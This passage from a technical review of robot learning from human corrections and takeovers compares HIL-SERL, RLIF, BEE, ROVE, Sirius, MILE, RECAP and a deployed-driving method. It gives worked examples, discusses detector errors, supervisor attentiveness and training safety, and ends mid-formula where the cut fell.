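HIL-SERL uses off-policy learning, which means it can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose. It stores its training data in two buffers. The first starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and adds only the human corrections made during practice. The second collects everything that happens during practice, including the corrections and the policy's own actions. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer.

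Suppose the first buffer holds 2,000 demonstrated steps and 1,000 corrected ones, and the practice buffer holds 20,000 steps, including the same 1,000 corrections. The corrections are under 5% of all recorded steps but about 19% of each batch. Unlike HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL doesn't train the policy to copy the corrections. If a correction was clumsy, the value function can learn to assign a higher value to a different action.

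### From first attempt to unaided success

To prepare for the memory-card task, an operator moves the arm by remote control and presses a button whenever the card is fully in. About five minutes of this typically gives 200 examples of success and 1,000 of non-success, enough to train the success detector. The operator then records 20 demonstrations.

Practice begins with a policy that can't yet do the task. Each attempt lasts up to ten seconds, and a scripted movement then returns the arm to a slightly different starting position. The operator takes over when the arm is heading somewhere it can't recover from or is stuck and would waste a lot of time. At first the operator takes over often and shows how to finish the task from various positions. Meanwhile, a computer keeps training the policy and sends updated versions to the robot. As the policy improves, short corrections are enough.

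Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task by hand. Doing so makes the value function's estimates too high, probably because it learns to associate bad positions with successes that the robot couldn't have achieved alone.

After an hour and a half of training, including resets and pauses, the policy inserted the card without help in all 100 tests. The 32,000 recorded steps amount to about 53 minutes of movement.

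### Comparison with imitation

HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in all 100 tests on each of 12 tasks. For ten of these, the researchers also trained an HG-DAgger policy with the same number of attempts and roughly as many interventions. Seven of the ten show the range of results:

| | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HG-DAgger time per task | HIL-SERL time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
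| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
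| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HG-DAgger averaged 54% over the ten tasks. The paper's average of 49.7% also includes two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, that used plain cloning as the baseline because corrections were impractical.

A policy that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so a perfect score on any single task doesn't rule out occasional failures. Over all 1,200 tests, an average failure rate above about 0.25% is unlikely. But the starting positions varied by only a few centimetres, and Luo and colleagues didn't test the policies in less orderly surroundings.

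Human effort was roughly equal in the comparison, but HIL-SERL also received a reward signal on every attempt. Corrections were still necessary for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same reinforcement learning method succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card and never with the dashboard panel, though it always flipped the object in the pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

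The share of time that the human spent in control fell to zero by the end of HIL-SERL's training, whereas with HG-DAgger it showed no steady decline. The human corrected the robot less as HIL-SERL's training went on, but still had to watch it just as much.

Luo and colleagues recorded where the gripper went while the robot learned the memory-card task. Over time, its positions formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, while HG-DAgger's were more scattered. The researchers argue that practice with a reward teaches the robot to get back on course from many nearby positions. The finished policies could also recover from some deliberate interference. When a person forced the gripper open in the middle of a task, the robot picked the object up again. The paper gives no success rate for these demonstrations.

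### Treating the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from the same laboratory, does not need the success detector that HIL-SERL requires. It builds on the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may prevent a collision by braking hard at the last moment. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid getting so close.

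RLIF gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for all others, so reinforcement learning favours behaviour that leads to few takeovers. The penalty also affects earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover five steps later still carries about 95% of the penalty, so a slow human reaction does less harm than in methods that label only a fixed number of recent actions as mistakes.

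A constant penalty left HACO's car parked at its starting point. RLIF has the same weakness if the supervisor intervenes only in dangerous situations, because a robot that does nothing then earns zero, the highest possible reward. The supervisor must also step in when the robot isn't making progress.

The theory behind RLIF separates the supervisor's judgement, which is how well they can tell that the robot is doing badly, from their skill at doing the task themselves. DAgger's policy can fall short of the best possible policy by as much as the supervisor's own control does, plus an allowance for small errors. For RLIF, the limit is set by the supervisor's judgement or skill, whichever is better, plus a similar allowance. Suppose the best possible score is 100, the supervisor judges the robot by a standard that would score 95, and their own control would score 40. Ignoring the allowances,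 the shortfall is at most 60 for DAgger and 5 for RLIF. This assumes that the supervisor usually intervenes when they should and that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the penalties it receives.

In simulation, the researchers used trained networks of varying quality as supervisors. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy:

| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
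|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, about 110 | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping, about 110 | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping, about 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 90 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 |

Plain cloning scored 44 on walking, 65 on hopping and 54 on the pen, so imitating the worst supervisors' corrections was worse than having none.

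RLIF had an advantage beyond its learning rule, however. Its simulated supervisors used a value function from a strong policy to help decide when to step in, even when their own control was poor. HG-DAgger's supervisors stepped in when the robot's action differed enough from the one they would have taken, which could itself be poor. When supervisors stepped in at random times, RLIF and HG-DAgger both averaged 67 on walking, and HG-DAgger was slightly ahead on the pen task. RLIF kept a clear lead only on hopping, with 91 against 51. When the worst walking supervisor also had poor judgement, RLIF's score dropped from 103 to 34. The evidence therefore supports RLIF for people who control the robot poorly but can tell good behaviour from bad.

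A human operator also used RLIF to train a real arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 tests. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of tests.

### Corrections that are only partly reliable

Instead of ignoring the content of a correction, a robot can learn which parts of it to trust. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, keep a pretrained VLA unchanged and use reinforcement learning to train a small residual policy, which adjusts the VLA's proposed actions. Another network learns to predict how a human would correct each proposal and how much such corrections vary. The adjusted action a must then satisfy

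(1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

where D is the number of values that make up an action, â is the predicted human correction, σᵢ is the spread of corrections in value i, and ε is a fixed limit. Software enforces the limit through a penalty that grows when the policy exceeds it. If people correct one joint consistently, with a spread of 1, moving 2 units away from the prediction adds 4 to the sum. For a joint with a spread of 3, the same movement adds only 0.44, so the policy has more freedom to find something better. When the researchers measured corrections on a phone-charging task, the spread differed about threefold between joints.

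BEE raised average success from 38.8% to 91.2% across three real tasks and one simulated task. RLT, a similar method that treats all parts of a correction alike, reached 57.5% with the same amount of data. The largest gain was in hanging a snack packet on a rack, where the original VLA always failed and BEE succeeded 85% of the time. The human controlled the robot for 17% of BEE's practice on that task, compared with 62% of RLT's. On a cloth-alignment task, though, BEE still needed human control for 65% of its practice. For that task and phone charging, the success rates cover only the final, most precise stage.

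Zhao and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL on some of these tasks and found that it wasn't competitive when given the same amount of data. They allowed 70 practice attempts per real task, plus about 20 recorded corrections. In the original paper, HIL-SERL's memory-card policy had at least 320 attempts, a minimum calculated from the limit of 100 steps per attempt. A robot rewarded only for success needs enough attempts to succeed sometimes, so the original paper's 100% success rates may not carry over to longer tasks with less practice.

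Corrections are even less reliable when a person takes over a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, the operator wears a headset and motion-capture equipment, and must match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then tend to hesitate or pull the hand back while they adapt. In the experiments, a policy trained with HG-DAgger copied this behaviour and did worse than one trained only on demonstrations.

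ROVE trains a value function with a penalty of 1 for each time step and 500 for a failed attempt. It also places a penalty of 500 at the end of the operator's adaptation period, so the value function assigns low values to the robot's mistake and the operator's hesitation but not to the recovery that follows.

The value function also gives more weight to the better outcomes in the recordings. Suppose half the recordings from a similar situation total −100 and half total −300. Their average is −200. If training counts underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, the estimate rises to −120, closer to what a good recovery achieves. Software then marks the 30% of movements that improve most on these estimates as good and the rest as bad, and the VLA learns to produce the good ones. RECAP, a method for training VLAs at larger scale, works in a similar way.

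Over three rounds of practice and corrections, success at wiping marks off a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. *ROVE* also reports that moving the 500-point penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success on the whiteboard to 50%. But that version also used a longer look-ahead to estimate values, which by itself had reduced success to 65%. The remaining difference is three trials out of 20, which could easily be due to chance.

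### Limiting the force of a mistake

HIL-SERL's unfinished policies try partly random actions on real hardware. For most tasks, a compliant controller limits the force of those actions. The policy chooses a target for the gripper ten times a second, and the controller pulls the gripper towards it as if through a spring and a damper. Leaving out compensation for the arm's own motion, the force is

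F = k e + d ė

where e is the gap between the gripper and its target, ė is how fast the gap changes, and k and d set the stiffness and damping. If the policy chooses a target 20 centimetres beneath the table, a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre would press down with 400 newtons. HIL-SERL caps the gap that enters the formula. With a cap of one centimetre, the same spring never presses harder than 20 newtons. The damping force has a looser limit, because the gap can change very quickly for an instant.

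The cap protects parts and motors during slow contact. The computer the robot helped assemble started up normally, which suggests the trained policies handled its delicate parts gently enough. The cap doesn't make the arm safe to stand beside, because the controller can't detect people, and a modest force can still trap a finger or injure someone through a sharp edge. The cap didn't apply in the Jenga and pan tasks, where the policy commanded forces directly. In the Jenga task, the robot also swung a whip at high speed.

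A workspace limit is a software boundary that the gripper may not cross, like the circles that kept ThriftyDAgger's gripper away from the pegs. It can protect people and equipment outside the boundary, but not the parts the robot is working on or a hand that reaches in. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues specify where attempts start but no boundary on later movements. BEE restricts the robot in another way, by letting reinforcement learning adjust only the right arm's joints in two-armed tasks while the VLA controls everything else. Zhao and colleagues observed that BEE's movements were smooth from the first attempts, whereas RLT's were visibly jittery early in training.

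None of these experiments counts collisions, dropped objects or emergency stops during practice, so they can't show how much less safe training is with HIL-SERL than with cloning. The RLIF paper leaves the safety of exploration to future work. HIL-SERL also needs the robot to be able to fail and start again hundreds of times, which is possible on a workbench but not in traffic.

### When the success detector is wrong

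A detector can miss a real success or reward a failure. If it misses a success, the robot gets no reward for a correct action and may learn to keep moving after the card is in place. Rewarding a failure is usually worse, because reinforcement learning will make the robot repeat it. This happened in OpenAI's simulation, where evaluators thought the gripper had grasped an object when it hadn't. Discounting makes the problem worse because a false success after two seconds is worth more than a real one after five.

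HIL-SERL's detectors were 95% to 99% accurate, but accuracy is a weak measure of their reliability. In a set of 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a detector that always output "failure" would be 83% accurate. The detector also checks images repeatedly during an attempt. If it wrongly reported success for 1% of images, with independent errors, it would do so at least once in 63% of attempts lasting 100 steps. Real errors tend to cluster in particular situations, which makes accidental rewards rarer but gives the policy a consistent mistake to exploit.

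Luo and colleagues collect extra images of cases the detector gets wrong and retrain it. They don't measure how a faulty detector affects the finished policy. For the Jenga task, a person judged each attempt instead. In BEE, an operator pressed a button to confirm success on three of the four tasks. These methods avoid the detector's errors but take more human attention. RLIF doesn't use a detector, but if a supervisor misses a failure, the robot receives no penalty for it.

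Even a perfect detector would reward only the result. A robot that scrapes the card against the slot before inserting it would get the same reward as one that slides it in gently, and discounting would favour the rougher movement if it was faster.

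## Sirius and π*0.6: correcting robots while they work

A robot can also learn while it does its job, rather than practising on a workbench first as HIL-SERL's robots did. It starts with a policy that works only some of the time, and a person watches and takes over when it gets into trouble, so the work still gets done. The recordings from each stretch of work train the policy for the next.

Most of those recordings show the robot acting alone, and HG-DAgger discards that part. To use it, engineers have to decide which of the robot's own actions are worth copying, and the timing of the takeovers can help with that.

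### What it means when nobody intervenes

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats the absence of a takeover as approval. In its example, a learner drives a rally car while an expert watches. When the expert takes over to keep the car from skidding off the track, the learner can copy the recovery. It can also infer that it should avoid the edge of the track, and that its driving was good enough wherever the expert didn't intervene.

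Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), turns these judgements into constraints on a value function. Actions the expert allowed must score on the acceptable side of a fixed threshold, and situations in which the expert stepped in must score on the other side. The expert's own actions are near-optimal examples of how to recover. Learning to stay on the acceptable side takes much less information than learning the best action in every situation.

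In tests on a simulated and a real car, EIL learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. That minute doesn't include the time the expert spent watching, and Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the expert still has to stay alert. If the expert looks away for five seconds, EIL counts everything the car does in that time as approved.

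Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), also from 2020, is simpler. It clones all the recorded actions, including the robot's, but gives the corrections extra weight so that they aren't outweighed by the much larger amount of uneventful driving or handling. It treats a robot action in the middle of a smooth run the same as one just before a person took the controls.

### Discounting the moments before a takeover

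Sirius, a system for robot arms introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023), does make that distinction. Its first policy is trained on 30 to 80 demonstrations. The robot then works with the current policy while a computer trains the next one on the data collected so far. An operator watches continuously and takes over with a 3D mouse when needed. Liu and colleagues chose human gating over robot gating because they wanted every task to succeed, and with the operator's help every task did.

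Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover, and all its other actions. Each step in class c gets the weight

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the recordings that belong to the class and P\*(c) is the share it should have in training. The policy then learns by minimising the average of −w(c) log π(a | s), so a step with a weight of 5 counts as much as five ordinary ones. Corrections get half of the training, and the actions just before a takeover get none. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other actions make up the remainder.

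Here is an invented set of 10,000 steps that includes 40 takeovers, with the weights that IWR would give if it also reserved half of the training for corrections:

| | Steps | Share of recordings | Share of Sirius's training | Weight in Sirius | Weight in IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Robot's last 15 actions before each takeover | 600 | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
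| Robot's other actions | 6,400 | 64% | 30% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Corrections | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

IWR would therefore nearly halve the demonstrations' influence and still train the policy to repeat the 600 actions that made someone step in.

The 15-action window is based on the reaction time of the researchers' own operator, which averaged about two seconds. If an operator were slower, some of the bad actions would fall outside the window and, in this example, have a weight of 0.47. Action Preference Optimization's ten-action window has the same limitation.

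### Three rounds on four tasks

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a square nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. Each round ended when the operator's corrective steps reached a third of the number of steps in the original demonstrations. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks when the policies were tested without the operator. The researchers put its advantage over the best earlier methods at 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. Its lead over IWR grew from round to round, which they attribute to a better policy producing better recordings for the next round.

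The 27% figure from the real robot is based on limited evidence. The researchers trained each method once, tested five saved versions in five trials each, and then ran 32 trials of the most promising one. A policy with a true success rate of 80% could easily score anywhere from 66% to 94% in 32 trials.

Their ablations in simulation support the weighting rule. Performance fell when they gave the actions before a takeover the same weight as other robot actions, and when they removed the special weighting of corrections or demonstrations. The best share for corrections was half. A smaller share underused them, and a larger one probably left the training data with too little variety.

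Recordings also pile up as a robot keeps working. Liu and colleagues capped the collection at 500 runs, which was about 15% of the total for the nut task and 30% for the tool task. They compared five rules for deciding what to delete, and only deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers first did as well as keeping everything. With that rule, training also reached a 90% success rate in half the time. Once a policy can handle routine work, another smooth run seems to add little.

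A standard reinforcement learning method did badly on the same recordings, even with rewards for success and penalties for the moments before a takeover. The operator had rescued every run, which made the work safer but left no failed attempts in the recordings to show where the robot's mistakes would have led. Liu and colleagues found that the method struggled to learn useful values from such data.

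### Modelling the supervisor's decision

Sirius uses a fixed rule to interpret takeovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model the decision to step in. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Someone is more likely to intervene if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and more likely still if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. The chance of a takeover is

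P = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q̄ − c)

where Q(s, a_h) is the value of what the human would do and Q̄ is the average value of what they expect the robot to do. The constant c stands for the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 when its input is zero and approaches 1 as the input grows.

The human's values aren't available, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the probability of a person choosing an action grows exponentially with its value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log probabilities. Suppose an operator would steer round a glass jar with probability 0.8 and go straight on with probability 0.1, and expects the robot to go straight on. The difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.1. If c is 1, the chance of a takeover is Φ(1.1), or 86%. For a plastic jar, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.3, and the chance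 of a takeover would be 38%.

MILE trains two networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also stands in for the human's policy in the formula. The other predicts what the human expects the robot to do. Half of the loss depends on how well the two networks predict when the human stepped in, and half on how well the policy predicts what the human then did. If the networks predict a takeover that doesn't happen, training adjusts both, so the policy also learns from stretches without takeovers.

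In simulation, MILE matched or beat HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF on four tasks after 15 runs with takeovers. But the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which gave it an advantage. A test with a real arm and a real person is more convincing. The arm had to push an eight-sided block through a tight hole, which the starting policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, couldn't do. After four rounds of three corrected runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

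Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the arm. The formula predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover, which would be right 60% to 70% of the time.

MILE assumes that people know what the robot is about to do. If an operator wrongly expects the arm to stop at the edge of the table, they won't step in, and MILE counts their inaction as approval of a movement they did not expect. The formula also uses only the current situation, though Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people sometimes wait for a robot to fail in a way they can still repair.

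### RECAP: corrections and practice in one pool

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with reinforcement learning in a much larger model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe the method, called RECAP, and the vision-language-action model that they trained with it. The model controls two arms with simple grippers, using three cameras and issuing 50 commands a second. RECAP works as follows:

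1. Engineers train the model and a separate value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one task.
2. The robot attempts the task. Some attempts run without help. In others, an expert operator watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.
3. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and all the attempts join the demonstrations in a single pool.
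4. The value function learns from the pool to estimate how far the robot is from finishing.
5. Software uses these estimates to tag each of the robot's actions "positive" or "negative". Corrections always get the positive tag.
6. The engineers retrain the model with the tag as an extra piece of text in its input. When the robot goes back to work, the input always contains the positive tag.

The engineers can repeat the last four steps for several rounds, along with further attempts. Each time, they start from the broadly trained model instead of the previous round's version, because they found that this prevents drift.

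### How an action earns its tag

As in ROVE, the reward is −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty at the end of a failed attempt. In an attempt that is going to succeed, the value V is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares the estimates before it and 50 steps later:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has about 3,000 steps left, or one minute at 50 steps a second. If it has 2,900 left after 50 steps, then A = −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of folding in 50 steps. If an arm instead swings up and crumples the shirt, leaving 3,200 steps after those 50 steps, A is −250.

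This comparison can trace a failure to its cause. Physical Intelligence's web post *π*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the portafilter, the handled coffee basket, into an espresso machine. The robot may have caused the problem much earlier by picking up the portafilter at the wrong angle. A good value function's output drops at the bad grasp, so the grasp gets the negative tag. Sirius would probably miss that mistake because it only discounts the two seconds before a takeover.

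Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off for a positive tag so that about 40% of the time steps in the robot's recent attempts count as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they tagged only about 10% as positive. An action with a positive tag was therefore among the robot's better ones, but not necessarily good or safe.

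The model can train on every recorded action, including the bad ones, because the tag distinguishes them from the good ones. Suppose half of the recorded actions in some situation grip a sleeve and half grip a collar, and 60% of the sleeve grips have a positive tag but only 20% of the collar grips do. Among the positive actions, sleeve grips then outnumber collar grips three to one, so a model that has learned the recordings well will choose the sleeve 75% of the time when its input contains the positive tag.

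Engineers can push this preference further. During training, the software leaves out the tag 30% of the time, so the model also learns what the robot does on average. They can then use

π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o)]^β

where o is what the robot observes. With β = 1, this is the same 75%. With β = 2, the sleeve's share rises to 90%. Amin and colleagues report that high values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they mostly rely on the cut-off and keep β moderate.

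Giving every correction a positive tag assumes, as DAgger does, that the expert is right. That assumption had failed badly on XPENG's humanoid, whose policy copied the operators' hesitation after each takeover. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts don't correct consistently. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found alone, and rely on practice to improve speed and finer details.

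### Laundry, coffee and boxes

The researchers measured success rates and throughput, the number of successful runs per hour. The table compares the finished policies with versions that had learned the same task from demonstrations only:

| Task | Time limit | Unaided attempts used for training | Attempts with corrections | Change from adding the robot's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
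| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Folding, labelling and stacking a box | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled in the second round, after a drop in the first |

Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The company's post reports that the espresso success rate also more than doubled, which doesn't fit the paper. If failures roughly halved and the success rate ended a little above 90%, the success rate must have started at around 80%.

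Physical Intelligence also publicised long runs in which the robot made espresso drinks for a day, folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates in a factory. The espresso run lasted 13 hours according to the paper, but the times of day given in the post are 18 hours apart. The company selected these runs and reported the figures itself. The runs show that the policies can keep working for a long time, but not how often a typical run goes wrong.

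### How much the corrections contributed

The T-shirt task had no corrections, so its result comes from reinforcement learning alone. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. Correcting the robot became difficult as it approached the speed of the person who had recorded the demonstrations.

The conference version of *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) added the opposite test, training a policy on demonstrations and corrections but not the unaided attempts. This policy did worse than the full method, which suggests that corrections can't replace practice. However, the test was again on T-shirts and shorts. The main experiment on that task had no corrections, and the researchers don't explain where the ones in this test came from.

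A third experiment shows that RECAP can remove a particular fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text of both versions, this improvement came entirely from unaided practice, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. It is therefore unclear which data removed the fault.

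Nobody tested the harder tasks (espresso, boxes and varied laundry) without corrections, so the gains on those tasks must be attributed to the combination. Amin and colleagues conclude only that the balance depends on the task and that using both generally works best.

The training method also affects the result. The researchers tried two other reinforcement learning methods on the same T-shirt recordings. One, advantage-weighted regression, gives less weight to actions with a low advantage, much as Sirius gives less weight to robot actions. It produced a fairly reliable policy that worked much more slowly than RECAP's. The other, a version of the standard algorithm PPO, also fell far short of RECAP. Both methods struggled to improve on the policy trained only on demonstrations.

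### What a failure means for safety

Halving the failure rate doesn't mean halving the number of accidents, because most of the failed boxes ran out of time. In the espresso task, dropping the portafilter or spilling coffee counts as a failure, but so does taking 201 seconds. The reward, like HIL-SERL's, also doesn't depend on how the robot gets its result, so the robot isn't penalized for swinging an arm close to someone's hand to save time, as long as the coffee arrives.

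During training, RECAP gives up some of the protection that Sirius provides. Its value function needs failed attempts to learn from, and no operator takes over to prevent failures in the unaided attempts. Crumpled shirts and badly folded boxes do little harm, but failures would be much more serious for a robot handling boiling water near people. The papers don't give counts of spills, breakages or collisions during training.

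RECAP's practice is probably safer than HIL-SERL's, partly because the robot starts with a policy that can already do much of the task and explores little beyond that policy's natural variation. HIL-SERL also updates its policy during practice, while RECAP updates between batches of work, which lets engineers test the new version before the robot uses it.

### When fewer takeovers are good news

Developers often measure progress by the intervention rate, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of recorded steps in which the human was in control. With Sirius, this share fell over the three rounds on all four tasks, and fell further than with IWR. On the nut task, the researchers also measured the number of takeovers per run and the length of each one, and both fell. These measures are useful because the share alone leaves out the burden that switching adds for the supervisor, which LazyDAgger's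 measure includes.

Liu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the operator trusted the robot more. That trust may be justified, but the intervention rate can't show whether it is. If a robot makes m mistakes and the supervisor catches a share d of them, then

takeovers = m × d

missed mistakes = m × (1 − d)

Suppose a new robot makes 20 mistakes in 100 runs and an alert supervisor catches 95% of them, which gives 19 takeovers and one missed mistake. Some months later, the robot makes only 12 mistakes per 100 runs, but the supervisor has grown used to smooth runs and catches 60%. Takeovers have fallen by 62%, to about seven, but missed mistakes have risen from one to almost five, so the work has become more dangerous even though the robot has improved.

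MILE's formula implies a similar problem. If tiredness or boredom raised the effort of stepping in from c = 1 to c = 2, the operator's chance of saving the glass jar would fall from 86% to 53%, even though the robot had not changed. People also differ in how much risk they accept. Sirius had only one operator per task, and Liu and colleagues caution that this person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk may have affected the results.

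An inattentive supervisor also spoils the training data. EIL treats every missed mistake as good enough. In the example above, Sirius gives a missed mistake a weight of 0.47, which an alert operator would have reduced to zero, so the next policy becomes more likely to repeat it. RECAP is less exposed because a mistake that delays or ruins the task can still get a negative tag without anyone stepping in, but it has no such protection against near misses that cause no delay.

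A falling intervention rate is stronger evidence of improvement when the robot also does well alone. HIL-SERL's rate fell to zero and its policies then passed 100 unaided tests on each task, so the supervisor can't simply have stopped paying attention. Liu and colleagues also tested each round's policy without the operator. Their runs with the operator kept succeeding as takeovers became rarer, so it's unlikely that the operator missed many serious mistakes. Success at the task doesn't rule out scraped gears or an arm passing too close to someone. A second person could look for such problems by reviewing a random sample of the runs without interventions and counting what the supervisor missed.

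## Training production cars on drivers' takeovers

The operators who corrected the Sirius and RECAP robots knew they were teaching. A production car with a driver-assistance system also has a human supervisor, but the driver is usually just trying to get somewhere. Drivers may take over because the car is about to hit something, has missed a turn, or is driving in a way they dislike.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used such takeovers to retrain a driving model already running in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. One of the paper's contact addresses is at the Chinese carmaker Changan. The paper cites *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026), with which it shares an author, for the idea that takeover records let a deployed model learn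 from its own experience on the road.

The model uses seven cameras and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, and the car starts to follow the one with the highest confidence score. Drivers or safety testers supervised the cars. Whenever one of them took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. About 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments, or up to 186 hours of driving.

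### Late and needless corrections

The simplest way to use these recordings is to clone them. At each moment, the model's target is the path the car took over the next six seconds. Suppose the car is heading for a pedestrian and the driver brakes two seconds later. The target is then two seconds of the model's mistake followed by four seconds of the driver's correction, so the model learns to keep going for two seconds before it brakes.

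HG-DAgger avoids this by training only on the human's actions, and Sirius gives no weight to the moments just before a takeover. But neither method trains the model on what it should have done in those moments, when a careful driver would already have been slowing down.

Drivers also take over when the model's plan is reasonable. A nervous driver might brake during a lane change that the car would have completed safely, and a model that copies the braking may learn to abandon good lane changes. The recording doesn't show what the car would have done without the takeover, so it can't be used to determine whether the takeover was necessary. Ren and colleagues don't report what share of their takeovers were unnecessary.

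### Moving the driver's correction earlier

Ren and colleagues deal with late corrections by shifting them in time. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the shifted path is

p′(s) = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

where Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The subtraction makes the new path start from the car's present position.

As an invented example, take a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 34 metres ahead. After two seconds, the driver takes over and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, stopping 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian. With a shift of 1.5 seconds, the software starts reading the recording 1.5 seconds later and subtracts the 15 metres that the car had covered by then:

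| Distance travelled after | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path | 10 m | 20 m | 28 m | 32 m | 32.5 m |
| Shifted path | 9.5 m | 15.5 m | 17.5 m | 17.5 m | 17.5 m |

The car now brakes after half a second and stops 16.5 metres short. That is safe but perhaps too cautious. A shift of 0.5 seconds would leave a more natural gap of 6.5 metres.

The car cannot follow some shifted paths exactly. In the example, a shift of 2.5 seconds starts the path after the driver has begun to brake, so the path begins at 8 metres per second while the car is still travelling at 10. The software accepts differences of up to 5 metres per second in speed and 30 degrees in heading. Beyond those limits, it uses a randomly altered version of the recorded path instead.

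Shifting can also put a manoeuvre in the wrong place. If the driver had turned right at a junction instead of braking, the same 1.5-second shift would start the turn 15 metres early, possibly over the kerb. In two of the four cases the paper illustrates, some shifted paths left the drivable area.

The software therefore adds the model's 32 plans as candidates, along with three variants of each. It makes the variants by stretching or shrinking the plan's forward and sideways distances by random amounts, typically around 30%. A plan to go 40 metres forward and 2 metres left might become one to go 30 metres forward and 2.5 metres left. These candidates matter most when the driver took over needlessly, because the model's own plan may then be the best one. With the five shifted paths and the recorded one, there are 134 candidates for each moment.

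### Choosing a better target

A second network, the scorer, gives each candidate a score for how desirable it is in that scene. Its training has two parts. In the first, it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the path the car actually took. Examples from the six seconds before a takeover count a tenth as much as the rest, because the car's path in those seconds is suspect.

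The second part applies only to those six seconds and lowers the score of the recorded path by reducing

ℓ = ln(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt))

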